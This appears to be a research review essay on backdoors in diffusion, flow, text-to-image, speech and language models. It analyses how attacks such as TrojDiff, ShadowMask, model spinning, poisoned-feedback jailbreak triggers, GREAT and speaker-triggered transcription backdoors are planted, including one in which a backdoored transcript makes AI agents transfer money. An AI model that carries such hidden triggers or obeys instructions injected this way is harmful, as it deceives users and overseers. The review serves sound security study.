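The step number t runs from 1 to T, which is often 1,000. The factor ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x₁ is nearly the original image and x_T is nearly pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and learns to minimise ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε_θ is its estimate of the noise. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard method. To make a new image, the sampling program draws x_T from a standard Gaussian and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

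Two common sampling programs are DDPM and DDIM. DDPM adds fresh noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many images. DDIM uses the same network but skips most of the steps. It can also run without fresh noise, and then the starting point alone determines the image.

Diffusion training never pairs a starting noise vector with a finished image. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) gives this as one reason why the GAN attack of Salem and colleagues does not carry over to diffusion models. The fidelity loss of Rawat and colleagues has a similar problem. It compares a finished output with the target ρ(z), so the attacker would have to run the whole chain of denoising steps for every trigger in every batch.

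Their other reason is that adding a pattern to the noise would push it outside the range from −1 to 1 in which the model roughly works. This is less convincing, since about a third of draws from a standard normal distribution fall outside that range even without a pattern.

### Two starting distributions

TrojDiff gives the model a second place to start. Ordinary users draw their noise from the standard Gaussian N(0, I), which is P_sample. The attacker draws from a shifted and narrower Gaussian N(μ, γ²I), which is P_trigger. Its centre μ is a faint copy of a trigger image δ, and each trigger has the form

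(1 − γ)δ + γε,

where ε is ordinary noise and γ lies between 0 and 1. Since ε is random, there are infinitely many triggers, all with the same picture faintly visible behind the noise. In a second version, the trigger is a small white square in the corner of otherwise ordinary noise.

Ordinary training teaches the network to undo a process that gradually turns training images into standard Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues add a second process, which gradually turns target images into the shifted Gaussian, and train the same network to undo both. Ordinary noise should then lead back to the data distribution (condition O2) and triggered noise to the target distribution (condition O1). As in the second-discriminator method for GANs, the attacker needs example targets but no function ρ to pair them with triggers.

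If the targets lie outside the normal data, Proposition 1 implies that the two conditions cannot both hold exactly, because the two Gaussians cover the same space.

In practice, ordinary and triggered noise overlap so little that an ordinary user would never draw a triggered vector. An ordinary noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components and a length of about 55, which varies by less than 1 from draw to draw. With the blended trigger image that Chen and colleagues used, triggered vectors have a length of at most about 40.

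Deng, Ye and Guo (2026) argue in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* that a network trained to estimate noise should respond to such differences, though this is less obvious. The network's input contains both an image and noise, so the network can improve its estimate by learning what images look like or by learning regularities in the noise.

Deng and colleagues tested this with number generators whose successive values follow a hidden pattern, adjusting the values so that each one, taken alone, looked like a draw from a normal distribution. To separate the two ways of learning, they replaced the training images with random values, so there was no image content to learn. With truly random noise, the lowest average error any network can then achieve is about 0.184, and their networks reached 0.187. Networks trained on patterned noise had an error below 0.184 when tested on the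 same kind of noise, and above it on truly random noise. When they shuffled the order of the patterned values, the advantage largely disappeared.

Deng and colleagues also found that networks trained on patterned noise made better-looking images when sampling started from the same kind of noise. They interpret TrojDiff's trigger as a similar learned cue, which the network uses to identify the distribution an image comes from. This plausibly explains why the attack works, but the evidence is indirect. They trained no backdoor, and their networks were small and learned only MNIST and CIFAR-10. But TrojDiff's trigger is a much cruder signal than a hidden order among normal-looking values, so a network that can detect such an order should detect the trigger easily.

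Chen and colleagues generate targets with a modified sampling program that takes the trigger into account at every step, but the victim's copy of the model runs the standard program. After release, an attacker who wants the targets therefore has to change the victim's sampling program as well as supply the noise. An accomplice inside the victim's company could do this, but an outsider who can only choose the noise could not.

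### What TrojDiff achieved

Chen and colleagues started from diffusion models that others had trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels. They tried three kinds of target: a class that the model already generates, a class from outside its training data (handwritten eights from MNIST), and a single picture of Mickey Mouse.

For the class targets, a triggered output counts as a success if an image classifier assigns it to the target class. Chen and colleagues also report attack precision, the share of triggered outputs whose neural-network features are close to those of real images of the target class. The table gives results for DDPM sampling, averaged over the two kinds of trigger. Scores for real test images from the target class are in brackets.

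| Model | Target class | Attack success rate | Attack precision | FID on ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | – | – | – | 4.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Horses (inside the data) | 84.70% (90.00%) | 75.85% (73.20%) | 4.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten eights (outside) | 99.55% (99.43%) | 75.40% (77.00%) | 4.80 |
| CelebA, clean | – | – | – | 5.88 |
| CelebA | Smiling faces with heavy make-up and a slightly open mouth (inside) | 94.65% (89.62%) | 83.40% (71.92%) | 5.65 |
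| CelebA | Handwritten eights (outside) | 99.45% (99.59%) | 72.30% (77.21%) | 5.55 |

When the target was a single picture, the outputs were practically identical to it, with a mean squared error of 0.0000125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.000138 on CelebA.

The attack was stealthy by the usual standard. The clean models in the table are copies that went through the same additional training without a backdoor. They are the right baseline for isolating the effect of the attack, but a victim might compare the backdoored model with the original, whose FID on CIFAR-10 was 3.18. The rise from 3.18 to 4.80 comes almost entirely from the additional training. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the public training code, which did not reach the original's score even when they trained a model from scratch.

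With DDIM sampling, handwritten eights still had success rates above 98%, but their precision fell to about 65% on both datasets. The largest rise in any of the FID averages was on CIFAR-10, from 4.25 for the clean model to 4.82.

The near-perfect success rates for eights show that triggered noise reliably produces images of the right class, but they don't measure how much of the class those images cover. A model that drew the same eight every time would have a success rate of 100%, and its precision could be perfect as well. The standard measure of variety is recall, the share of real images that have a close counterpart among the generated ones. Chen and colleagues report recall for ordinary outputs but not for triggered ones, so the variety that O1 requires is untested.

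For the same reason, the high precision for smiling faces is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues read it as a sign that the outputs are even closer to the training images than real test images are. But a generator that produced only the most typical faces, with little variety, would also have high precision.

The families of targets are also narrower than in the earlier work on GANs. In Salem and colleagues' experiment combining CIFAR-10 photographs with MNIST digits, triggered noise produced all ten digits, whereas TrojDiff's outside class contains only handwritten eights. Each class is still open-ended, since nobody could list every way to write an eight.

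TrojDiff and another backdoor attack, BadDiffusion, both appeared in 2023. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) credits BadDiffusion with first planting a backdoor in a diffusion model that generates images from noise alone, and describes TrojDiff as an extension to more kinds of target. Chen and colleagues, however, call TrojDiff the first such attack.

The only independent comparison of TrojDiff and BadDiffusion, by Lin and colleagues, tested both on CIFAR-10 with a single fixed target, a picture of a cat. TrojDiff's mean squared error was 0.07, against 0.02 for BadDiffusion, and planting its backdoor took 23 hours instead of about one. An error of 0.07 is thousands of times larger than the one reported in the TrojDiff paper. The two tests used different target images, and small differences in set-up may matter a great deal when the reported error is so close to zero, but the gap is a reason for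 caution about the original figures. Lin and colleagues did not test the class targets.

### A trigger patch with no randomness

Chen and colleagues left a little noise on the white square used as a trigger. When they removed the noise, so that the square was the same in every trigger, attack precision for handwritten eights on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.3% to 40.1% with DDPM sampling. It also fell by 29 to 37 points in the other three tests with eights. The outputs always had an abnormal grey square in the corner.

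They conclude that every pixel of the trigger must be random, because the model cannot turn fixed pixels into diverse outputs. If that were the whole explanation, it would matter for open-ended families, because varied targets would require triggers that vary in every pixel.

The other results from the same test do not fit this explanation well. Images of horses and faces vary much more in their corners than images of handwritten eights, where the corners are almost always black. Yet the precision for horses hardly changed, from 72.7% to 73.2%, and no test with horses or faces lost more than 4.5 points. The Mickey Mouse target is a single picture, so there is no variety to reproduce, but its error on CIFAR-10 rose about 160-fold, from 0.000015 to 0.00243.

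TrojDiff's sampling formulas point to a simpler cause. At each step, the program multiplies the network's noise estimate by the amount of noise in the trigger, then subtracts both the result and the trigger from the current image to estimate the finished image. Where the trigger has no noise, the multiplier is zero, so the network has no influence on those pixels. Under the formulas, they end up mid-grey whatever the target is.

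This explains the grey square and the measured errors. A grey corner stands out on a handwritten eight with a black background but is less conspicuous in a photograph of a horse. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a grey square a tenth as wide as the picture adds an error of about 0.0025 if the background is pure black or white. Chen and colleagues measured errors between 0.0022 and 0.0035 for the single picture.

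The test shows that this particular construction needs some noise in every pixel. It is weak evidence that varied targets need varied triggers in general, because the rest of the noise remained random even with a fixed square, which still left infinitely many triggers. The fixed square worked worse, but it has a theoretical advantage. Its triggers have zero probability under P_sample, like those with 50 zero components in the experiments of Rawat and colleagues, so the objection from overlapping Gaussians no longer applies.

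The blended trigger gives somewhat better evidence about randomness. When the trigger image dominated the noise, traces of it remained in the outputs, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a lack of random space for learning. When the noise dominated, triggered noise became hard to tell from ordinary noise. The success rate for horses dropped to 83.4% with DDPM and 79.1% with DDIM, and some outputs belonged to other classes. An attacker with a varied family of targets therefore has to keep the triggers varied and distinct from ordinary noise. However, these tests used only horses, and the changes were modest over most of the blending range.

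The sampler also affects how much the triggers need to vary. With DDIM, when no fresh noise is added during sampling, an attack needs many triggers to produce many targets. DDPM does add fresh noise, which can vary the target even when the trigger stays the same.

Flow models, a newer relative of diffusion models, are usually deterministic, like DDIM. They learn a path from each point of a starting distribution to a point of the data distribution. Qi and Xu (2024), in *TrojFlow*, describe a backdoor in a generative model as a transfer from a trigger distribution to a target distribution. They argue that flow models are well suited to this attack because they can connect any two distributions, which removes much of the special construction that TrojDiff needs. Since the path adds no randomness, all the variety among the targets must come from the triggers.

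### Backdoors that ordinary noise activates

Since attackers rarely control the noise on a victim's computer, some put the trigger in the text prompt instead. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trigger in the noise but makes it common enough that ordinary randomly sampled noise can activate it.

TEMPO-Diffusion targets a victim who uses a diffusion model to make extra training images for a classifier. The victim requests images of a class, such as a particular traffic sign. For one chosen class, some of the images show a different class with a small magenta square added. A classifier trained on these images may learn to associate the square with the wrong sign. Earlier attacks of this type affected the whole denoising process, but TEMPO-Diffusion confines the trigger to a limited stretch of it. Triggers near the beginning or middle worked much better than triggers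 near the end, when most of the picture is already settled.

Aiken and colleagues varied the number of targets by using 32, 128, 512 or all available images of the target class and placing the square in one, four or nine possible positions in the output. All 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class and nine positions give 45,000 combinations, a large family that the attacker could still list.

The boundary is less sharp than it sounds, because TrojDiff also learned its eights from a finite collection. But Chen and colleagues treat that collection as a sample from a class and check whether new outputs belong to the class. Aiken and colleagues instead count how often the magenta square appears, so their results don't show whether the model has learned to put squares on new pictures or reproduces the pictures it was given.

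As the number of targets grew on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, the square wrongly began to appear when somebody requested the target class itself. Aiken and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, made worse by the unequal sizes of the classes. They used a single position in all later experiments, so the main results don't cover varied positions.

In those experiments, the square appeared in 2.7% to 28.5% of victim-class images made from ordinary noise, and in at most 0.3% of images of unrelated classes. The backdoor therefore breaks condition O2 on purpose. Anyone who looked through a few dozen images of the victim class would probably see a magenta square, although Aiken and colleagues note that a real attacker could use something subtler.

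With DDPM sampling, adding the trigger raised the rate at which the model produced targets by less than six percentage points in eight of nine tests. In one CIFAR-10 test, the rate rose from 28.5% to 29.7%. With this sampler, the model behaves much like one trained on poisoned data, which produces targets at a fixed rate regardless of the noise. With DDIM sampling, the trigger had a much larger effect, raising the rate in the same test from 18.0% to 92.2%.

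The experiments give some direct support to Rawat and colleagues' worry about synthetic training data. Aiken and colleagues trained classifiers on images from the backdoored models and then added the square to test images. In the version where any class could be the target, classifiers trained on DDPM images gave the attacker's label to 95.0% of these test images on CIFAR-10, 98.5% on GTSRB and 86.9% on a new collection of Canadian and US signs. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.3 points. A more selective version was meant to change the label of only one class, but the square also changed the labels of other classes.

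### From Gaussian noise to masked text

Some language models now generate text by diffusion too. A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks, called mask tokens, and fills them in over many steps, often several per step. During training, the noising process replaces words with masks until only masks are left, and the network learns to restore the words.

Unlike an image model, a masked diffusion language model has only one starting state, a row of mask tokens. It samples words at random as it fills in the masks, so varied targets would not require varied starting points, as with DDPM.

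*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of two starting distributions to these models. Its attack, ShadowMask, replaces the row of masks with a random mixture in which each position holds a trigger token with probability ρ (here a number, not the function that pairs triggers with targets) and otherwise a mask. A row of 100 positions has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible mixtures. Training teaches the model to turn such mixtures into texts from a target distribution, while rows of ordinary masks still lead to ordinary text.

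In theory, ShadowMask covers very large families of triggers and open-ended families of targets, but each backdoor in the experiments had only one fixed trigger, a word or an emoji, and one fixed target text. An output counted as a success if it matched that text.

By this measure, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a question-answering model with eight billion parameters. Another language model gave good grades to 82.0% of its answers to ordinary questions, compared with 85.3% after the same training without a backdoor. In a smaller model, the attack also succeeded 100% of the time, whether generation took 32 steps or 1,024.

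Cao and colleagues compared ShadowMask with simple data poisoning, in which the attacker adds triggers and targets to the training texts but leaves the noising process alone. For a target of 36 tokens, poisoning succeeded 53% of the time and ShadowMask 95%. They acknowledge that their attack needs control of the training process, which is a stronger assumption than poisoning requires. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) followed in November with a defence designed for these models.

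The 36-token text was the longest target they tried. Reproducing it exactly tests memory, and a model could do that without being able to produce varied texts that share a meaning or purpose. For diffusion models, the best evidence on open-ended targets still comes from TrojDiff's small images of horses, faces and handwritten eights.

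## What changes when the trigger is a meaning and the target is a property of the output?

In GANs and image diffusion models, attackers define a family of triggers geometrically, for example as all noise vectors with 50 zero components. In models that take prompts, attackers can define families by meaning. A trigger can be any text that mentions a certain person or any angry sentence, and a target can be any flattering summary or any black-and-white picture.

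No equation defines what belongs to such a family, so researchers have to test a sample. They collect members that were not used to plant the backdoor and count how many work, usually using another model to judge.

### Summaries with a chosen slant

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model-spinning experiments, the trigger is a fixed name, and any accurate output with the attacker's slant is a target. They tested the attack on continuing news text with GPT-2, summarising with BART, and translating German and Russian into English. They used existing classifiers to detect whether an output was positive, negative, toxic or insulting, or implied a success or a disaster.

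The attacker cannot rely on training examples, because nobody has written slanted summaries of every article that might mention the name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead connect the classifier to the model during training. The language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, but the classifier takes finished text as input. So they feed the classifier a blend of all the words, weighted by probability, which they call pseudo-words. Training can then shift the probabilities towards text the classifier accepts.

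The training loss has four terms. The first two train the model to produce the slant on triggered inputs and good summaries on ordinary ones. The other two train it to keep its summaries good on triggered inputs and to avoid the slant on ordinary ones. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed the last two terms, the attacker's classifier detected the slant in almost 100% of the triggered outputs, but these were no longer usable summaries, and the word-overlap score ROUGE-1 fell from about 42 to below 2.

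The main test used BBC articles that the model had not seen, with a name in each replaced by the trigger. The table shows how many summaries had the target property.

| Wanted property | Original model | Spun model, triggered articles |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| Negative | 58.8% | 73.6% |
| Toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% |
| Insulting | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Implies a success | 14.6% | 43.4% |
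| Implies a disaster | 9.3% | 47.6% |

Summary quality fell little. With the positive slant, ROUGE-1 was 40.2 on triggered articles and 41.9 on ordinary ones, compared with 41.7 for the original model. Translation quality fell more. The share of German–English translations with the target property rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but the BLEU score on triggered texts fell from 39.4 to 32.1.

A spun model makes its target more likely but does not guarantee it. About a third of the triggered summaries were still not positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say this is because the effect depends on where the name appears in the article, and because some news is too grim for a summary to be both coherent and positive. They also tried fifteen names, from very common to invented, and the share of positive summaries rose by 8.4 to 29.5 percentage points.

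These figures depend heavily on the classifiers. According to the toxicity classifier, the original model wrote toxic summaries of nearly a third of BBC articles, which is hard to believe. Training and testing also used this same classifier, so part of the increase may come from wording that it happens to score highly. In the published samples, the spun GPT-2 keeps repeating one enthusiastic adjective. No human readers judged the outputs, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov leave the persuasiveness of spun text to future work.

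The attack's stealth varied more than the results on BBC articles suggest. With GPT-2, the share of positive texts rose from 48.3% for the original model to 94.4% with the trigger, but fell to 34.8% without it. For patent summaries, the share rose from 83.6% to 91.7% with the trigger and fell to 44.3% without it. Anyone with a clean model for comparison would have noticed these drops. They probably occurred because part of the loss penalises the slant on ordinary inputs by rewarding the opposite slant.

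The spin also weakened as it passed to other models. When a victim trained a new summariser on data that included a spun model's summaries, 53.7% of the new model's triggered summaries were positive, compared with 41.2% for a clean model. When the victim instead trained a spun summariser further on clean data, 44.8% were positive.

### One trigger for every request

Companies often train chatbots with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This is one way to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

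*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed that an attacker who supplies some of the human feedback used to train a model can plant a trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests in general. Without the trigger, the model behaves safely.

The attacker only has to make the model comply when the trigger is present, because the user's request determines what the answer contains. The family of targets is therefore as large as the set of requests a safe model would refuse, although the trigger is still a single fixed string.

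### Attributes in generated pictures

Text-to-image models use a text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors, which guide a diffusion model as it removes noise. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) planted backdoors in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, and left the rest of the system unchanged.

In one version of the attack, the model ignores the user's prompt and draws a fixed scene. In the other, it follows the prompt but adds an attribute, such as a black-and-white style. The second version has an open-ended family of targets because the target image depends on the prompt.

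Both versions train a copy of the clean encoder to match the original on ordinary prompts and, on triggered prompts, to give the vectors that the original gives for the attacker's description. Planting one backdoor this way took less than two minutes. ReD, Rawat and colleagues' method for GANs, also uses a clean model as the standard for ordinary inputs.

Struppek and colleagues tested the encoders on 10,000 captions held out from training. For attribute targets, the similarity between the triggered vectors and the intended ones stayed about the same whether an encoder contained one backdoor or 32. Sample pictures also showed the added attributes, though the attack sometimes failed to change the appearance of celebrities. The researchers report no success rate for attributes because they found that a single rate did not capture such varied behaviour. The evidence that the attack works across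 all prompts is therefore weaker than for model spinning, where a classifier checked every output.

Most of their triggers were unusual characters that a user would be unlikely to type. But in one experiment, the trigger was an ordinary English word for a group of people, and the encoder added attributes to anyone described with it. Users would activate this backdoor regularly, and the resulting images would look like the output of a socially biased model.

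### A region of meaning

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the trigger open-ended as well. In its attack, SemBD, the trigger is a scene made up of a subject, an action, an object and a place. Any sentence that describes this scene should activate the backdoor, whatever its wording.

SemBD changes the layers that pass information from the prompt to the picture. These layers multiply the prompt's vectors c by matrices W. If another wording has vectors c′, then

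‖Wc − Wc′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖c − c′‖.

Sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar vectors, so the layers' outputs for them are similar too. Training on several wordings of a trigger therefore also affects many wordings that the attacker never wrote.

The inequality also applies to sentences that almost describe the scene, which should not activate the backdoor. The training loss therefore has one part that matches triggered prompts to the target description and another that keeps the model's behaviour unchanged on fragments of the trigger. These correspond, respectively, to fidelity and stealth in the GAN attacks.

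Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 new sentences with the trigger's meaning, and all of them activated the backdoor in Stable Diffusion v1.5. In a further test with five pairs of trigger and target, the average success rate was 99.9% for that model and 99.6% for the larger SDXL. Ordinary pictures stayed about as good as before, with an FID of 23.8 compared with 24.5 for the clean model.

The boundary of the trigger family is much less precise than these rates suggest. The table shows how often sentences outside the family activated the backdoor, based on 100 sentences of each type.

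| Prompt | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Place missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Related scene | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues also report lower overall rates of false activation, 3.0% and 5.7%. They measured these on the kind of fragments that the attack was trained to ignore, so the table is a better guide to what users would see. Without the part of the loss that deals with fragments, the rates were about 78% and 81%. Giving this part more weight lowered the success rate on SDXL to about 73% at one setting, without further reducing false activations.

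Only the trigger is open-ended in SemBD. Each backdoor has one target description, and the pictures differ because the diffusion model starts from random noise.

### Damage to ordinary prompts near the target

Backdoors can also affect a model's output when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, repeated the black-and-white attack of Struppek and colleagues and then asked the backdoored model for black-and-white pictures without using the trigger. The model sometimes drew them in colour, which showed that the attack had damaged its normal ability to produce the target style.

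To measure the effect, they compared the vectors that the clean and backdoored encoders, f_clean and f_bd, gave for the same prompt x:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x)).

The drift is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction. The test used 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures and 120 matched prompts with neutral words such as "photo". The average drift was 9.4 times as large for the black-and-white prompts. For a backdoor that added blur, the ratio was 3.2.

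The pictures also fit their prompts less well. A separate model that scores this fit gave significantly lower scores to pictures from the black-and-white prompts than to those from the neutral ones (p < 0.001), and the worst-affected prompts lost about a third of their original score. Earlier tests missed this because they averaged over thousands of captions, very few of which mention the target style.

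Chen and Zhu explain the damage geometrically. Training pulls triggered prompts towards the target's location in vector space while holding ordinary prompts in place. The target hardly moves, but the space around it warps, so prompts with related meanings shift in the same few directions. Measurements of the vectors around black-and-white prompts fit this explanation.

The damage is not universal. When the target was a dog, the drift was only 1.5 times as large for related prompts as for unrelated ones, and the picture scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that the most vulnerable dog prompts still suffered serious harm, but their figures give this little support. Among the worst 5% of prompts, the loss was slightly larger for dogs than for unrelated subjects, and among the worst 1% it was slightly smaller. They also tested an attack that adds one new word to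 the encoder's vocabulary without changing its other weights, and found almost no damage to nearby prompts.

For attribute targets, a good average FID is weak evidence of stealth. A tester would have to examine prompts close to the target, which requires guessing what the target is.

### Anger as a trigger

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used human feedback to plant a backdoor that depends on two properties of a prompt. The model is meant to give a harmful answer when the request is violent and the user sounds angry, and to behave safely otherwise. Neither property requires any particular word, and the two can easily occur together in real conversations.

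GPT-4.1 generated 4,700 angry statements for training and another 560 for testing. Human evaluators checked a sample of the training statements and found that about 97% expressed anger. Both attacked models were small language models with a little over a billion parameters each.

The table gives results for the higher of two poisoning levels. The baseline is a backdoor trained with one rare word as its only trigger.

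| Model | Backdoor | Harmful answers, training triggers | Harmful answers, unseen angry triggers | Harmful answers, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | One rare word | 67.0% | 41.5% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | GREAT | 79.5% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| OPT | One rare word | 81.2% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| OPT | GREAT | 80.0% | 77.5% | 13.3% |

GREAT worked almost as well on unseen triggers as on training triggers. Using varied training triggers is enough to explain much of this result, though Dutta and colleagues credit their method of choosing statements that represent the whole range of anger. A backdoor trained on many randomly chosen angry statements succeeded on 63.0% of unseen triggers with Llama and 70.5% with OPT.

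The success rates overstate the backdoor's effect. The models with the rare-word backdoor had not been trained to respond to anger, yet they gave harmful answers to 41.5% and 32.0% of angry, violent requests, so they were evidently not very safe to begin with. The increase over this baseline, 34 percentage points for Llama and 46 for OPT, is a better measure of what GREAT added.

The unseen triggers were also fairly similar to the training ones. GPT-4.1 wrote both sets, and apart from a group of general statements, both covered the same 120 scenarios in different styles. Dutta and colleagues therefore also tested two new topics, and the backdoor still worked. They report a single rate of harmful answers for all other inputs, so readers cannot tell whether the model separates calm violent requests from angry ones.

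A family of triggers can arise when the attacker trains the model on only one. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. It describes a 14-billion-parameter model that misbehaved when the prompt contained a certain instruction. One rewording of the instruction raised the share of misaligned answers from 17.5% to 23.8%, while others weakened the effect to varying degrees without removing it.

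### A person's voice as a trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors in speech models that activate whenever a particular person speaks. The family of triggers is everything that person might say. The attacker tampers with the model in advance, using public recordings of the person, and needs no access to what the person later says to the model.

A transcription model is supposed to write the same words no matter who says them, but its internal vectors contain information about the speaker. The attack first trains the model to tell speakers apart and then links one speaker to an output the attacker chose. In the simplest version, the model replaces everything that speaker says with a fixed phrase.

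Krčo and colleagues tested the backdoor on 190 clips of the person's real speech, from recording sessions they had not used in training. The backdoor activated on 90.2% of the clips with Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, and 97.0% with Parakeet, a model from Nvidia. On clips of other people, it activated 1.7% and 0% of the time, respectively. When they chose four other people as triggers for Whisper, the success rates were lower, between 49.9% and 67.7%.

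The model responds to acoustic features, which do not always single out one person. For one of the targeted speakers, the backdoor wrongly activated on 10.9% of clips from the 16 people with the most similar voices, and 10 of the 16 activated it at least once. The backdoor also failed more often on the original target's voice when the sound was limited to the frequencies of a telephone line, with the success rate falling from 90.2% to 53.2%.

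Models that combine speech and language were less selective. One version of Qwen2.5-Omni produced the attacker's phrase for 92.4% of the target speaker's clips, but also for 19.5% of the clips in a standard collection of other people's speech, which is often enough that any user would quickly notice.

Krčo and colleagues then made the target open-ended too. The model had to transcribe the person's words correctly except for a negation added or removed to reverse their meaning, so the target output depended on what the person said. This worked on 35.0% of the clips where such a change was possible, compared with 3.4% for the clean model by the same measure. Transcription also became less accurate for everyone. On one collection of clean speech, the word error rate rose from 6.7% to 19.7%.

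The comparison is informative because both experiments used the same model, trigger and amount of training speech. With a large family of triggers, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time when the target was one phrase. When the target was a rule, the success rate fell by more than half and the attack was less stealthy. Krčo and colleagues suggest that the rule is harder to learn because it requires grammatical knowledge and only one or two words in each training example differ from the correct transcript.

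In another version with a simpler target, Whisper transcribed the person's words and added an instruction to transfer money. The instruction appeared in 93.2% of the person's transcripts. When Krčo and colleagues gave some of these transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent.

### Is it still a backdoor?

A noise vector with 50 zero components practically never occurs by chance, so a model that responds to it in a special way is suspicious. Triggers based on meaning, such as an angry user or an article about a politician, are common in ordinary use, and every language model responds to the topic and tone of a prompt, sometimes in undesirable ways. If a model writes unusually favourable summaries about one politician, an attacker may have planted the behaviour, or the model may have learned it from newspapers.

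Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* how much the answer can depend on the starting point. They assume that the attacker is the model's builder. They tried to make Llama 2 positive or negative about a politician, a company and a social issue. Some of their backdoors required particular words in the prompt, while others responded to the topic itself. GPT-5-nano rated how negative Llama 2's responses were, from 0 to 1.

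The clean model scored 0.13, so it was already rather positive. Attacks meant to make it more positive averaged between 0.11 and 0.15, hardly any change. Attacks in the negative direction averaged between 0.17 and 0.48. An attacker may therefore have planted a positive slant that nobody can distinguish from the model's usual positive tone.

Das and colleagues conclude that topics generally work better than particular words as triggers for a negative slant. Most of this advantage comes from one method, which used answers written by the more capable GPT-4. Another topic-based method averaged 0.21, about the same as the word-based ones.

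That second method also shows how hard it is to tell a backdoor from a bias. Its scores stayed close to the clean model's when at least half of the training examples were ordinary, and rose to between 0.24 and 0.58 only when every example was a negative answer about the topic. Such training doesn't teach the model to limit its negativity to that topic, so the model may have become more negative about everything. Das and colleagues checked the models' general ability with a multiple-choice exam, which would not reveal such a change.

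Such attacks can still reasonably be called backdoors, partly because somebody chose the behaviour and hid it from users, which matters for deciding who is responsible. A planted slant can also be far more specific than anything a model would pick up from its training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that biasing a model with slanted texts requires a large supply of them, while spinning works even for people and products that nobody has written about yet. Three of their fifteen names were invented, so the model could not have absorbed opinions about them, yet these names raised the share of positive summaries by 22 to 28 percentage points.

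On the other side, the word suggests a switch that is either on or off, but families defined by meaning have unclear boundaries. SemBD sometimes activates on incomplete scenes, and the speaker backdoors on similar voices. In one test, a spun summariser reacted strongly to the name of a company similar to its trigger company. *Semantic Containment* separates its findings from "classical" backdoors on the grounds that rewording would completely disable a classical trigger. But that criterion would exclude GREAT and SemBD, which were planted deliberately and meant to survive rewording.

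A more serious objection is that a model's behaviour does not reveal the intentions behind it. Struppek and colleagues used their attack to make an encoder ignore words associated with nudity, which many people would call a safety feature. Ordinary safety training similarly teaches a chatbot to refuse violent requests, where the "trigger" is a meaning and the "target" is any polite refusal. A definition based only on behaviour would make every such chatbot backdoored. Defining backdoors by intent avoids this, but an investigator who has only the finished model cannot apply that definition.

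The word "backdoor" is most useful for behaviour that somebody planted without telling users and that is clearly stronger on triggered inputs than on similar ordinary ones. Checking the second condition requires comparing the model with a clean one on both kinds of input. In the main spinning experiment, the share of positive summaries rose by 24.1 percentage points over the clean model on triggered BBC articles and fell by 0.9 on ordinary ones, so the effect was selective. For patents, it rose by 8.1 points with the trigger and fell by 39.3 without it, so the model had mostly become less positive in general. An investigator without a clean model would see only the gap between triggered and ordinary summaries, which was 25 points for the news articles and 47 for the patents, and could mistake the less selective backdoor for the stronger one.

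## Can a defender find or remove a backdoor whose triggers cannot be listed?

A defender can reject a model after finding a single trigger, or a single output that a clean model could not have produced. Rawat and colleagues proved that many backdoored generators must sometimes produce such outputs from ordinary noise, but this can happen so rarely that nobody will ever see one.

### Why a continuous generator leaks

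The detection probability is the chance that an ordinary noise vector gives an output outside the support of P_data. Proposition 2 of Rawat and colleagues states that this probability is greater than zero if four conditions hold:

- The support of P_trigger lies within the support of P_sample.
- Every point in the support of P_target is at least a distance ε > 0 from every point in the support of P_data.
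- The generator G* is continuous.
- G* sends every trigger to a point in the support of P_target.

As in the toy generator without a jump, noise vectors close to a trigger also give abnormal outputs. For any trigger z*, every noise vector within some radius δ of z* gives an output less than ε from the target G*(z*). No normal data lies that close to a target, and an ordinary noise draw has a positive chance of landing within δ of z*.

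If G* has Lipschitz constant L, we can set δ = ε/L, which gives a lower bound:

detection probability ≥ P(‖Z − z*‖ < ε/L), with Z drawn from P_sample.

The proof uses only one trigger, so it also covers infinite families. Each additional trigger has its own leaking neighbourhood, so a larger family can only raise this bound.

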